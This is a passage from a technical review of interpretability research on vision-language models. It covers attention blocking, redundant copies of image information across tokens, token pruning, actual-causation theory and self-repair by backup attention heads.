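Samyadeep Basu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models collect visual information in the last image tokens before using it. Neo and colleagues also tested these possible relays by blocking the last row of image tokens from reading the rest of the picture in all layers, and performance did not drop. The model evidently does not need a summary there for this task. The test did not rule out the text tokens as relays, since they could still read every patch.

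A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results. Replacing the object and its ring broke 96% of the model's answers, and blocking the final position from attending to them had the strongest effect in the middle and later layers.

### Video, and questions about location

Studies of video models have mostly found a small direct effect. *From Vision to Language* has the most useful comparison, because it also includes a condition with no video. Two models had to choose between a correct description of a video and a slightly altered one. The researchers applied each block in every layer, so information could not get around it in layers outside a window. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

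| Model and type of description | No video | Video hidden from the instruction and the two descriptions | Video hidden from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | −13 | −11.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | −19 | −15.5 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | −13 | −10.6 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | −15 | −12.6 | +0.2 |

Removing the video measures its total effect, and blocking only the prompt text from attending to the video reproduces nearly all of that effect. Blocking the response's own attention to the video hardly changes accuracy. It still changed between 3% and 8% of individual choices, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. On a third type of question, about the order of events, both models scored below chance even with the video, so those results are hard to interpret.

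*Map the Flow* tests whether the text-mediated pathway is enough. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the team blocked the edges from the video to the final position in all layers, along with most other edges that had seemed unimportant, leaving 42% of the total. The model's score on TVBench, a benchmark about events in time, fell from 51.5 to 51.2. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen edges lowered the score to 40.1.

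The total effect can be modest as well. Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, hid the video from every text position in every layer, so the models had to answer without it. The models kept 48% to 70% of their normal performance through guessing and general knowledge. On benchmarks like these, blocking the video can be expected to lower the score by about half at most. Hiding the video only in the last 40% of the layers barely reduced performance.

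Hiding the image from the final position can do much more damage when the task requires an exact location. *Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divided LLaVA-1.5-7B into four blocks of eight layers and, one block at a time, hid the image from the position that predicts the next token. On GQA, accuracy stayed within a point of the original 61.9% for every block. On RefCOCO, where the model has to give the coordinates of a box around a described object, blocking layers 8 to 15 lowered the score from 58.3 to 2.0. Hiding the image from the text tokens in the same layers lowered it to 14.1. Both routes were necessary here and neither could replace the other, whereas redundant routes can.

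The GQA result shows that generating an answer to such questions depends very little on the final position reading the image directly. Huang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that it depends very little on vision. But in the same model, hiding the image from the text tokens in the first eight layers lowered GQA accuracy to 39.4%, though sinks may account for some of that drop. The RefCOCO result also makes the small exception in Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' data more interesting, because the only question type with a hint of direct flow asked where something was.

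### Does the final position read the image directly?

Salazar and colleagues contrast two accounts of how visual information reaches the final position. In the account of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, it goes through the question. In that of Neo and colleagues, the final position reads the object's tokens directly. Even if a model can use both routes, the first account has almost no direct flow, while the second has a clear one.

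Several differences between the experiments can be ruled out as the main explanation. Model size is one, because Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Neo and colleagues used. Block width is another, because Neo and colleagues' ten-layer window reduced performance by 18%, and Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' window was only one layer narrower. The choice of measure doesn't explain much either, because Zhang, Yadav and colleagues recorded probabilities, which should normally fall before accuracy does. They also hid the whole image, which should do at least as much damage as hiding one object.

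The remaining difference is in the questions and prompts. Most of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' questeither name the possible answers or call for yes or no, while Neo and colleagues had the model complete "It is a" with the name of an object the prompt hadn't mentioned. Neither team tested both kinds of question in the same experiment. Even that might not settle which route the model normally takes because, as Salazar and colleagues point out, blocking tests whether a model can answer without a route, and a model may be able to do without one it ordinarily uses. They turned to activation patching for that reason.

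## Forms of redundancy across tokens

A model can do without a token that it normally reads if other tokens hold the same information. Blocking that token produces a null result, and so does blocking a token that never mattered. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases only by blocking other tokens as well.

### Copies, parts and combinations

Let $m(S)$ be the logit margin of the correct answer when the model can read only the image tokens in the set $S$. A token $t$ is irrelevant if adding it never changes the margin, whichever other tokens the model can read:

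$$m(S \cup \{t\}) = m(S) \quad \text{for every } S$$

Two tokens $a$ and $b$ are redundant if either one alone gives the same margin as both together, and the margin is lower without them:

$$m(\{a\}) = m(\{b\}) = m(\{a,b\}) > m(\varnothing)$$

Blocking one token in an otherwise intact model tests the first equation only for the set of all other tokens. The equation holds for that set whether the token is irrelevant or redundant, because for a redundant token it fails only for sets that leave out the token's copies.

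Both definitions concern what the model uses. If a token holds a perfect copy of the car's colour but no later position reads it, the token counts as irrelevant, even though a classifier trained on the token's state would find the colour.

Information can also be spread over tokens without being copied. In a distributed code, each token holds a part of it. In synergy, no token helps alone and only the combination does. Suppose the question is "Are the two cars the same colour?", with one token per car, and each car is equally likely to be red or blue. One car's colour leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, while the two colours together settle it. Logicians call this pattern XOR, or exclusive or. Here are the margins for four small models with two tokens, A and B:

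| Model | Both readable | A blocked | B blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either token is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: each token adds half | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| XOR: only the combination helps | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking A has no effect in the OR model or in the model where only B matters. It also has no effect on accuracy in the sum model. Synergy is the easiest form to detect, because blocking either token removes the whole margin.

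Redundancy is very hard to detect when there are more copies. Suppose five tokens in different parts of the picture each suffice for the answer, and the experimenter blocks each image token independently with probability one half. All five are blocked with probability $0.5^5 = 1/32$, or about 3%. On 1,000 yes/no questions, the model would lose every copy on about 31 and guess half of those correctly, so accuracy would fall by about 1.6 percentage points. In the XOR model, the same block would remove necessary information on 75% of the questions, because the answer requires both tokens.

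The calculation assumes the copies are placed independently. If all five lie side by side on one car, blocking the top half of the picture will usually remove all of them or none.

Object recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B behaves much like the OR model. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked LLaVA to list the objects in a photograph and checked whether the list included a particular one. It did in 58.1% of cases. Replacing a random 48% of the image tokens with an average token at the language model's input lowered the figure only to 54.8%. Replacing just the object's own tokens, which made up 8% of the image on average, lowered it to 19.4%. Replacing a random half of the image leaves about half of the object's tokens in place, and these must usually have been enough for the model to list the object.

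The team also replaced only the inside of each object, leaving a rim one token wide, and the model still listed 55.3% of the objects. This figure probably overstates the redundancy a little, because small objects have no tokens inside the rim and so were left unchanged.

### Where the copies come from

The simplest source of redundancy is that most objects cover more than one patch. In *Beyond Intermediate States*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single patch can convey. They gave the model LLaVA-Next one image token, repeated to fill a row, and prompted it to name the content. From one patch of a carrot, the model predicted "Carrot" with a probability of about 80%. Most patches were less informative, and the top word's probability averaged about 24% across 6,400 patches from 100 images.

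The same team removed single tokens from complete images and compared the model's word probabilities before and after. For most patches in their example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. These changes were small enough that Yang and colleagues worried about rounding errors and switched to removing blocks of nine tokens. A token that is sufficient alone but has little effect when removed from a full set fits the OR model. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a description of a whole picture may not depend on any one object in it.

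Copies can also lie outside the object, as in the ring of patches that Neo and colleagues replaced around each object. The order of objects in a row is a more precise example. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares and asked questions such as which colour was to the left of the green square. They trained a linear classifier on the squares' tokens, taken just before they entered the language model, to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The classifier was nearly perfect on new images. It also gave the matching position for background tokens above and below each square, so information about the order was spread across vertical strips of the image.

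To test whether the model used these strips, the team patched in tokens from a second image with the colours swapped. If the first image had red on the left and blue on the right, the team replaced the tokens for its red square with those for the red square on the right of the second image, and did the same for blue. Each position kept its colour, and only the encoded order changed. A model that relied on the order in those tokens should switch its answer from "red" to "blue".

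In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the squares together with their background strips reliably changed the answer, both at the language model's input and in its layers up to about the 24th. Patching only the squares did not reliably change it at any layer. The background evidently held information about the order that could override the information in the squares' own tokens.

The two interventions differ in size as well as location. A square covers 4 of the 144 image tokens, while the two strips, each four tokens wide and the full height of the picture, cover 96. Patching also creates a conflict between the copies, which blocking does not, and the outcome depends on how the model resolves that conflict. Patching the background without the squares would help show whether the squares' copies have any effect when the background's copies conflict with them.

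A further experiment suggests that the squares' tokens can affect the answer on their own. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square that had stood alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, where chance was 33%. Patching only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer. Their information about order therefore mattered once the encoder's was gone, as the definition of redundancy requires. However, the language model had built this information itself, and it may do so more strongly when the encoder's version is missing.

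How the strips arise depends on the encoder. Gemma-3-4B's encoder adds a position code to every patch before its first layer, and the strips are present from the start. The classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 on background tokens in a square's column and 0.20 elsewhere. Qwen2-VL's encoder handles position only inside its attention modules. The classifier started at chance on this encoder, and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers. Pixtral-12B was an exception because patching strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, which apparently computes the order with little help from the encoder.

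There is some evidence that this signal matters in ordinary photographs too. Adding the classifier's directions to every image token of Qwen2-VL-2B, with a strength chosen on other images, corrected 18 of 52 mistakes about left versus right or above versus below, while adding random directions corrected 9.

Some models hold redundant information about an image by design because they receive it more than once. InternVL-3.5 takes a small version of the whole image and several enlarged tiles, and encodes each separately. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in one version or both. They scored the model on listing the object and on localisation (giving the coordinates of a box around it).

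| Object's tokens replaced in | Localisation lost (points) | Listing lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The small version | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| The tiles | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Both | 61.4 | 50.1 |

This pattern is much closer to redundancy than to synergy, although the copies are unequal and the small version clearly contributes more to localisation. For listing, the two separate losses add up to 16.1 points, and the joint loss is three times as large. Under synergy, the separate losses would have been large and their sum would have exceeded the joint loss. The researchers call the pattern synergy because neither version can make up for the other when both are damaged, but that is equally true of the OR model.

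*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* gives good reason to doubt that the register tokens in LLaVA-1.5 hold a summary of the whole image, and so that they act as a backup for much of it. The average of these tokens was almost the same across 1,000 images, with cosine similarities above 0.99, which makes it unlikely that they summarize any particular image. Removing them did not lower the model's scores, but that result alone would not rule out a summary, because the ordinary patches could hold the same content.

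A token that enters the language model without content can still acquire some later. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) gave the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 nine labelled images from three classes and asked it to label a tenth. They report that the attention heads that move class information from images to text read it from sink tokens. This is consistent with the finding about LLaVA-1.5's encoder, because the transfer happens at about layer 16, and by then an image token may have gathered information from many others.

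Text tokens may hold further copies. Just before that transfer, removing the directions that separate the classes from the image tokens lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and removing the corresponding directions from the text tokens lowered it by 3.2. The 3.2-point drop is only weak evidence of a copy in the text, because removing random directions one layer later lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

Finally, a text token can attend to several image tokens at once, so averaging over them can hide the loss of one patch, just as it can at the final position.

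### Copies or disuse in the shallow layers

Fan and colleagues blocked different sets of image tokens in the first layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model. They averaged the scores over four benchmarks and over the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

| Image tokens blocked in the shallow layers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6 |
| The 10% that receive the most attention | 72.7 |
| The other 90% | 71.5 |
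| The first 288 | 72.6 |
| The last 288 | 72.4 |

The tokens are ordered row by row, so the first and last 288 cover the top and bottom halves of the picture. No group was necessary, regardless of its size or how much attention it received.

This could be redundancy, where every group contains enough copies to replace the rest, or disuse, where the text takes no useful content from the image this early. The blocks in the table can't distinguish the two because each leaves at least 57 image tokens unblocked. If there are copies, they probably don't lie only on the object, because blocking half the picture would then often have removed all of them.

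Blocking every image token should distinguish between the two explanations, since it leaves no copies to read. Doing this in the first layer lowered the average to 65.2, which looks like redundancy. But blocking them in the first two layers caused almost no drop when the team redirected the text's attention to a single image token. This worked about equally well for each of the four tokens they tried, including the one in the top left corner of the picture. Redundancy could explain this only if even a corner patch held a usable copy of whatever the question asks about.

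The result for layers 2 to 7 is clearer. The text could not read any image token in these layers, and its attention went to the fixed system text instead, but the average fell only from 72.6 to 72.1. Copies in other image tokens cannot explain why the drop was so small, because the block covered all of them. The text apparently does not need to read the image in these layers.

That does not show that the model takes nothing from the image in the shallow layers. The middle layers remained open, so text tokens could have attended to the same image tokens again there. The redundancy would then be between layers instead of between tokens. To test for it, an experimenter could block the middle layers with and without the shallow ones and compare the drops in performance. Attention to the image in the shallow layers may also contribute something. With layers 1 to 7 blocked, the 7-billion-parameter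 version lost only half a point on GQA, but its score on the perception part of the MME benchmark fell from 1,508 to 1,411, or about 6%.

Disuse is hard to reconcile with Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, who found their largest effect when they hid the image from the question in the early layers. The need for an attention sink and their use of probability instead of accuracy may each explain part of that effect. There is a larger discrepancy in GQA accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Huang and colleagues measured 39.4% with the image hidden from the text in the first eight layers, whereas Fan and colleagues measured 57.2% with seven layers blocked. Neither experiment redirected the attention, so sinks cannot explain the gap. Blocking one more layer is not a very convincing explanation either, because Fan and colleagues saw serious damage begin only at around the ninth layer. The two blocking methods probably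 differed in some other way.

In the middle layers, the effect of blocking depends heavily on which image tokens are blocked. Blocking the 10% with the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered GQA accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while blocking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93%. Blocking all the image tokens lowered accuracy only about two points further than blocking the top 10%, so the most attended tokens have few substitutes elsewhere in the image. Keeping only the top 5%, or about 29 tokens, gave an average score of 71.3 on the four benchmarks. Some of those 29 may well be copies of one another, but these experiments do not test that.

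### What an object is and where it is

Tokens that are redundant for one question can be necessary for another. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all positions after the image from attending to an object's tokens, either in one layer or in six consecutive layers. Localisation became much worse when they blocked attention in the early and middle layers of the LLaVA models or in the middle and later layers of InternVL-3.5. The models' ability to list the object remained largely stable whichever layers were blocked.

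LLaVA-1.5-7B lost two thirds of its correct answers when the object's tokens were replaced at the input, so the second result does not show that the models can recognise the object without those tokens. Information about the object could have bypassed the block through layers outside the window or through other image tokens. The unblocked layers probably contributed, because blocking groups of layers impaired listing more than blocking single layers did.

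Three further experiments suggest why localisation is more fragile:

- The team shuffled all of the image tokens at the language model's input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, listing did not suffer (it rose from 58.1% to 62.4%), but localisation collapsed from 35.3% to 1.9%.
- Shuffling only the tokens within the object left localisation at 35.3%.
- When the team copied random tokens from the object into the area around it, the predicted boxes grew to match.

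LLaVA seems to draw its bounding box around the positions that hold the object's tokens, regardless of how those tokens are arranged inside the box. Any of a car's tokens may be enough to identify it as a car, but only the outermost ones mark its edges. If so, the object's identity is encoded roughly as in the OR model, while its extent is a distributed code in which each edge has its own tokens.

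InternVL-3.5 fits this account less well, since shuffling the tokens within the object nearly halved its localisation score, from 72.6% to 37.7%. The scoring also makes localisation look more fragile than naming, because a slight error in the box can lose points. A box has to overlap the true one by at least 50%, 70% or 90% to count, whereas the object's name only has to appear somewhere in the list.

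### Pruning as evidence

Engineers prune image tokens to save computing time, and often find that a model needs few of them. Yang and colleagues kept 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and retained about 90% of its performance on five benchmarks. Fan and colleagues pruned at the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, keeping about ten image tokens from there on, and its GQA score fell by 0.7 points.

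Such results show that the remaining tokens are sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for the benchmark, but not that the discarded tokens were irrelevant. In the OR model, one engineer could discard A and another B, and each would find that the model still works. Pruning in the middle of the network is even weaker evidence of irrelevance, because attention in the many earlier layers could have already copied information from the discarded tokens to the text and the other image tokens.

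Random pruning gives a rough idea of how many copies there are. When Yang and colleagues kept a random 64 of LLaVA-Next's 576 tokens, the model retained about 84% of its performance, compared with 91% for their own selection. Under random pruning, each token has a one in nine chance of surviving, so five independent copies would all disappear 55% of the time, and twenty copies 9% of the time. The 84% result therefore suggests that there are many copies, or that the model can answer many of the questions from the general scene or by guessing.

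*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* offers another explanation, which is that few tokens carry meaning. Of the tokens inside an object's bounding box, only about 2% resembled the object's name at the language model's input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. But this does not explain why random pruning works, because random pruning removes informative tokens at the same rate as empty ones. If an answer depended on one informative token that had no copy, keeping a random one in nine tokens would remove that token eight times out of nine.

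The paper makes a better case for irrelevance with what it calls dead tokens. These make up about 30% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, look much the same in every picture, and resemble no meaningful word. Removing them raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Their sameness across pictures is the most important evidence, because it means they hold little information about any particular image that other tokens could duplicate. Random removal lowered scores most on tasks that require locating an object, from 54.0 to 48.5. On general questions the score fell only from 58.7 to 57.2, as expected if an object's identity is duplicated across more tokens than its location.

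Better scores after pruning do not prove that the removed tokens carried no information. When Yang and colleagues randomly removed 80% of LLaVA-OneVision's image tokens, its score on a benchmark with several images per question rose from 59.0% to 61.4%. The removed tokens must have included many informative ones, but the shorter input may have been easier for the model to handle.

An almost unchanged score can also hide many changed answers. Fan and colleagues compared their pruned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original on 12,000 GQA questions. Pruning turned 325 right answers wrong and 234 wrong answers right, a net loss of less than one percentage point. Altogether, 1,125 answers (about 9%) changed. Some of the changes were only in wording, such as "computer" for "monitor", but even in those cases the pruned tokens had affected the model's choice of word.

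## Overdetermination, pre-emption and self-repair

Lawyers and philosophers often use the but-for test to decide whether one event caused another. According to *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), A is a cause of B under this test if both happened and B would not have happened without A. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume in the eighteenth century and credit David Lewis with its modern form, from 1973.

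Blocking attention to a group of tokens is a but-for test, which checks whether the model's answer would change without that attention. Suppose a model sees a red car and answers "Red". The experimenter blocks attention from the final position to the car's image tokens. If the model still answers "Red", that attention fails the test. But Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that Lewis regarded this kind of dependence as sufficient for causation, not necessary, so the attention may still have been a cause.

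### How causes can fail the test

In symmetric overdetermination, two causes act together and either would have been enough alone. Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest. The forest would have burned without either one of the matches, so neither match passes the test, even though together they started the fire. The OR model in the previous section behaves the same way, since blocking either of its two tokens alone leaves the margin at 8.

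In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it if the first cause had been absent. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. A vision-language model would show this pattern if its final position normally took the colour from the image, and a later attention head retrieved it from the question tokens only when the final position lacked it.

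Mueller argues that both problems bias interpretability research because many of its methods intervene on one component at a time. For example, if two neurons can each raise a third to its maximum, removing either one alone would hardly change anything, and a search over single neurons would miss both. Models may also store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

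Mueller's examples of pre-emption are backup attention heads, which take over when an experimenter removes the heads that normally perform a task. According to Mueller, removing single heads would reveal the main head but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a backup that made up for the whole loss would hide the main head's role too, just as Billy's rock hides the role of Suzy's.

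Mueller adds that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated symmetric overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel causes in a network usually add up, so removing one lowers the output by a measurable amount. The experiments on image tokens come close to demonstrating it, since LLaVA-1.5-7B could still list most objects after losing half of its image tokens. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues only checked whether the object was in the list. The margin may have fallen without changing the list, so the effects of these copies could also add up.

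### Chains and contingencies

Lewis used causal chains to handle pre-emption. On his account, C causes E if a series of events links them and each event depends on the one before it, even if E does not depend on C. Suppose Billy puts down his rock as soon as Suzy throws hers. Once her rock is in the air, whether the bottle breaks depends on the rock's flight, because Billy is no longer going to throw. The flight depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw correctly counts as the cause.

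Chains of dependence do not solve the case where both rocks are already in the air, or the case of the arsonists. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives, but fire B would have destroyed it anyway, so the destruction does not depend on fire A, even through intermediate steps.

Chains of dependence can also link events that we would not call cause and effect. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, which Mueller retells, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. The same applies to relay tokens. Even if the question tokens depend on the image and the answer depends on the question tokens, the answer may not depend on the image, because the question tokens also carry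 the question. Mueller expects dependence to carry through a chain in a neural network only in special cases, such as when everything has to pass through one bottleneck.

Halpern and Pearl change the test itself. An effect may not depend on its cause as things stand, but it may do so under a contingency, meaning that certain other variables have values chosen for the test. Halpern revised the definition in 2015. As *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains, the revised version only allows contingencies that hold variables at the values they actually had. $X = x$ is then an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if both occurred and if there is an alternative value $x'$, and a set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that

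$$X \leftarrow x', \quad W \leftarrow w \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{not } \varphi$$

In addition, $X$ must not contain anything superfluous. If $W$ is empty, this is the but-for test.

A model with three variables shows how this works. Let $I = 1$ if the image tokens carry "red", $T = 1$ if a text relay carries it, and $A = 1$ if the answer is "Red". The relay copies the image, and either source is enough for the answer:

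$$T = I, \qquad A = I \text{ or } T$$

| Intervention | I | T | A | Corresponding experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Intact run |
| Set I to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Remove the colour from the image tokens at the input |
| Set T to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Remove the colour from the relay |
| Set I to 0, hold T at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Hide the image from the final position only |
| Set I and T to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hide the image from the final position and remove the colour from the relay |

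When $I$ becomes 0, $T$ also becomes 0 and the answer changes, so the image passes the but-for test and is a cause under either version of the definition. Hiding the image only from the final position gives a null result because it leaves $T$ at 1.

The relay is a cause under the original version but not under the revised one. The original version allows the contingency $I = 0$, under which the answer is "Red" only if the relay carries the colour. The revised version requires $I$ to keep its actual value of 1, and the answer is then "Red" whatever the relay carries. The pair of image and relay is not a cause under the revised version either, because changing the image alone would be enough to change the answer.

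Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the experimenter treats the image as fixed background and represents the two readings by separate variables, $D$ for what the final position takes from the image and $T$ for what it takes from the relay, with $A = D \text{ or } T$. Under the revised version, neither reading is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Halpern and Pearl accept that the answer depends on the model, and consider it an advantage that people have to argue about which model represents the situation best.

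The main objection to choosing contingencies freely is that things that did nothing would count as causes. If nobody had started fire A, the burning of the house would have depended on fire B. So if every contingency were acceptable, fire B would be a cause of the damage even though it never reached the house. Likewise, every idle backup in a neural network would be a cause of the answers it could have produced. Halpern and Pearl therefore try to exclude contingencies that interfere with the process actually under way. The revised version of their definition does this by allowing variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

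The three-variable model cannot represent this difference. If the final position used the relay only when the image was missing, the equation would be $A = I \text{ or } (T \text{ and not } I)$, which gives the same answer as $I \text{ or } T$ in every case. Separating the two requires another variable, $U$, for the final position's use of the relay:

$$\text{overdetermination: } U = T \qquad\qquad \text{pre-emption: } U = T \text{ and not } I$$

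with $A = I \text{ or } U$ in both. In the intact run, $U$ is 1 under overdetermination and 0 under pre-emption. If the experimenter hides the image from the final position and holds $U$ at its intact value, the answer survives under overdetermination and fails under pre-emption.

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a widespread consensus that no definition of causation will fit all the cases philosophers have come up with. The revised definition is still useful for attention blocking because it specifies an experiment.

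### Standing copies and triggered repair

A standing copy is information that the model already uses from a second place in the intact run, and blocking attention does not change its contribution. In triggered repair, a later component changes its contribution because attention was blocked. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mostly in text-only models.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell less than it would have from losing the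 layer's direct contribution alone. It should have fallen at least that much, since the replacement may also disrupt later layers.

In one of their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the preferred token's logit, but lower it less when an attention layer that raises it is removed. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

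McGrath and colleagues describe the two patterns with a toy model. The input is $u$, a component outputs $x = u$, and the rest of the network adds $f$:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

$$\text{erasure: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A standing copy would be $f = u$. For $u = 3$, removing the component by setting $x$ to 0 has these results:

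| | f, intact | y, intact | f, after removal | y, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standing copy | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the component changes nothing under either erasure or self-repair, but under erasure it had no net influence on the output to begin with, whereas under self-repair it supplied the whole output. A standing copy contributes 3 in both runs, so removing the component lowers the output from 6 to 3. If 3 is enough for the right answer, accuracy stays the same but the margin shrinks. An unchanged margin does not prove self-repair, though, because averaging within an attention head can also hide the loss of one copy.

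McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the source of backups. McGrath and colleagues also asked which component is responsible for an output, the one that produced it in the intact run or the one that would have replaced it, and suggested using actual causation to approach the question.

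### How much repair, and why

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from a training corpus. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

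They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

Part of the effect comes from plain arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that is proportional to its length. Heads often agree with the rest of the stream, so removing one tends to shorten it. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes everything that remains larger. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component reacts, the logit changes by

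$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 20, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.40 − 0.51 = −0.11, so a 2% change in the divisor conceals almost four fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, and treat the figure as a rough indication.

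Rescaling can make a block look weaker when the experimenter measures logits, margins or probabilities. It cannot keep an answer from changing, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so preserves their order.

Another source of self-repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often account for much of this repair, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

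Their more speculative explanation is that each layer improves on a draft of the prediction. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one normally does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. In support, they report that backup heads in GPT-2 started to work when given the input of the main heads. However, they saw no repair for some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, which counts against the explanation.

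Layers also counteract each other when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Unrelated vectors of the same dimension would have a similarity close to zero. The five families include Qwen2, which supplies the language model in Qwen2-VL.

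Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up and down to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the response was almost linear. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer could add some of the missing direction back, especially early in the network, so compensation can begin one layer after a cut. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this addition may come from a separate mechanism. The correction pattern is also absent from GPT-2, which has the best-documented backup heads, so it cannot be the general explanation of self-repair.

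Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is never really triggered. They had four models judge factual statements as true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually, from full strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its complete reversal ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E$ of later components. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Most components followed a straight line instead:

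$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components always oppose the main signal, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. In this view, the cut only reveals a connection that already existed.

This is good evidence against a hidden switch, at least for the one task studied. But triggered repair still differs measurably from a standing copy. The repairing component's connection exists before the cut, but its contribution changes when the cut happens, whereas a standing copy's contribution stays the same.

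### Freezing the backup

The most direct test holds a suspected backup at its output from the intact run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Removing the three heads that normally copy the name lowered the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the main heads were removed again with the backups frozen at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

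The backups were partly standing copies and partly repair triggered by the cut. They already contributed 0.57 before the cut, but their contribution rose afterward and freezing them caused a loss, which would not have happened with pure standing copies. The loss was only about half of what the backups had gained, so other components presumably compensated in turn.

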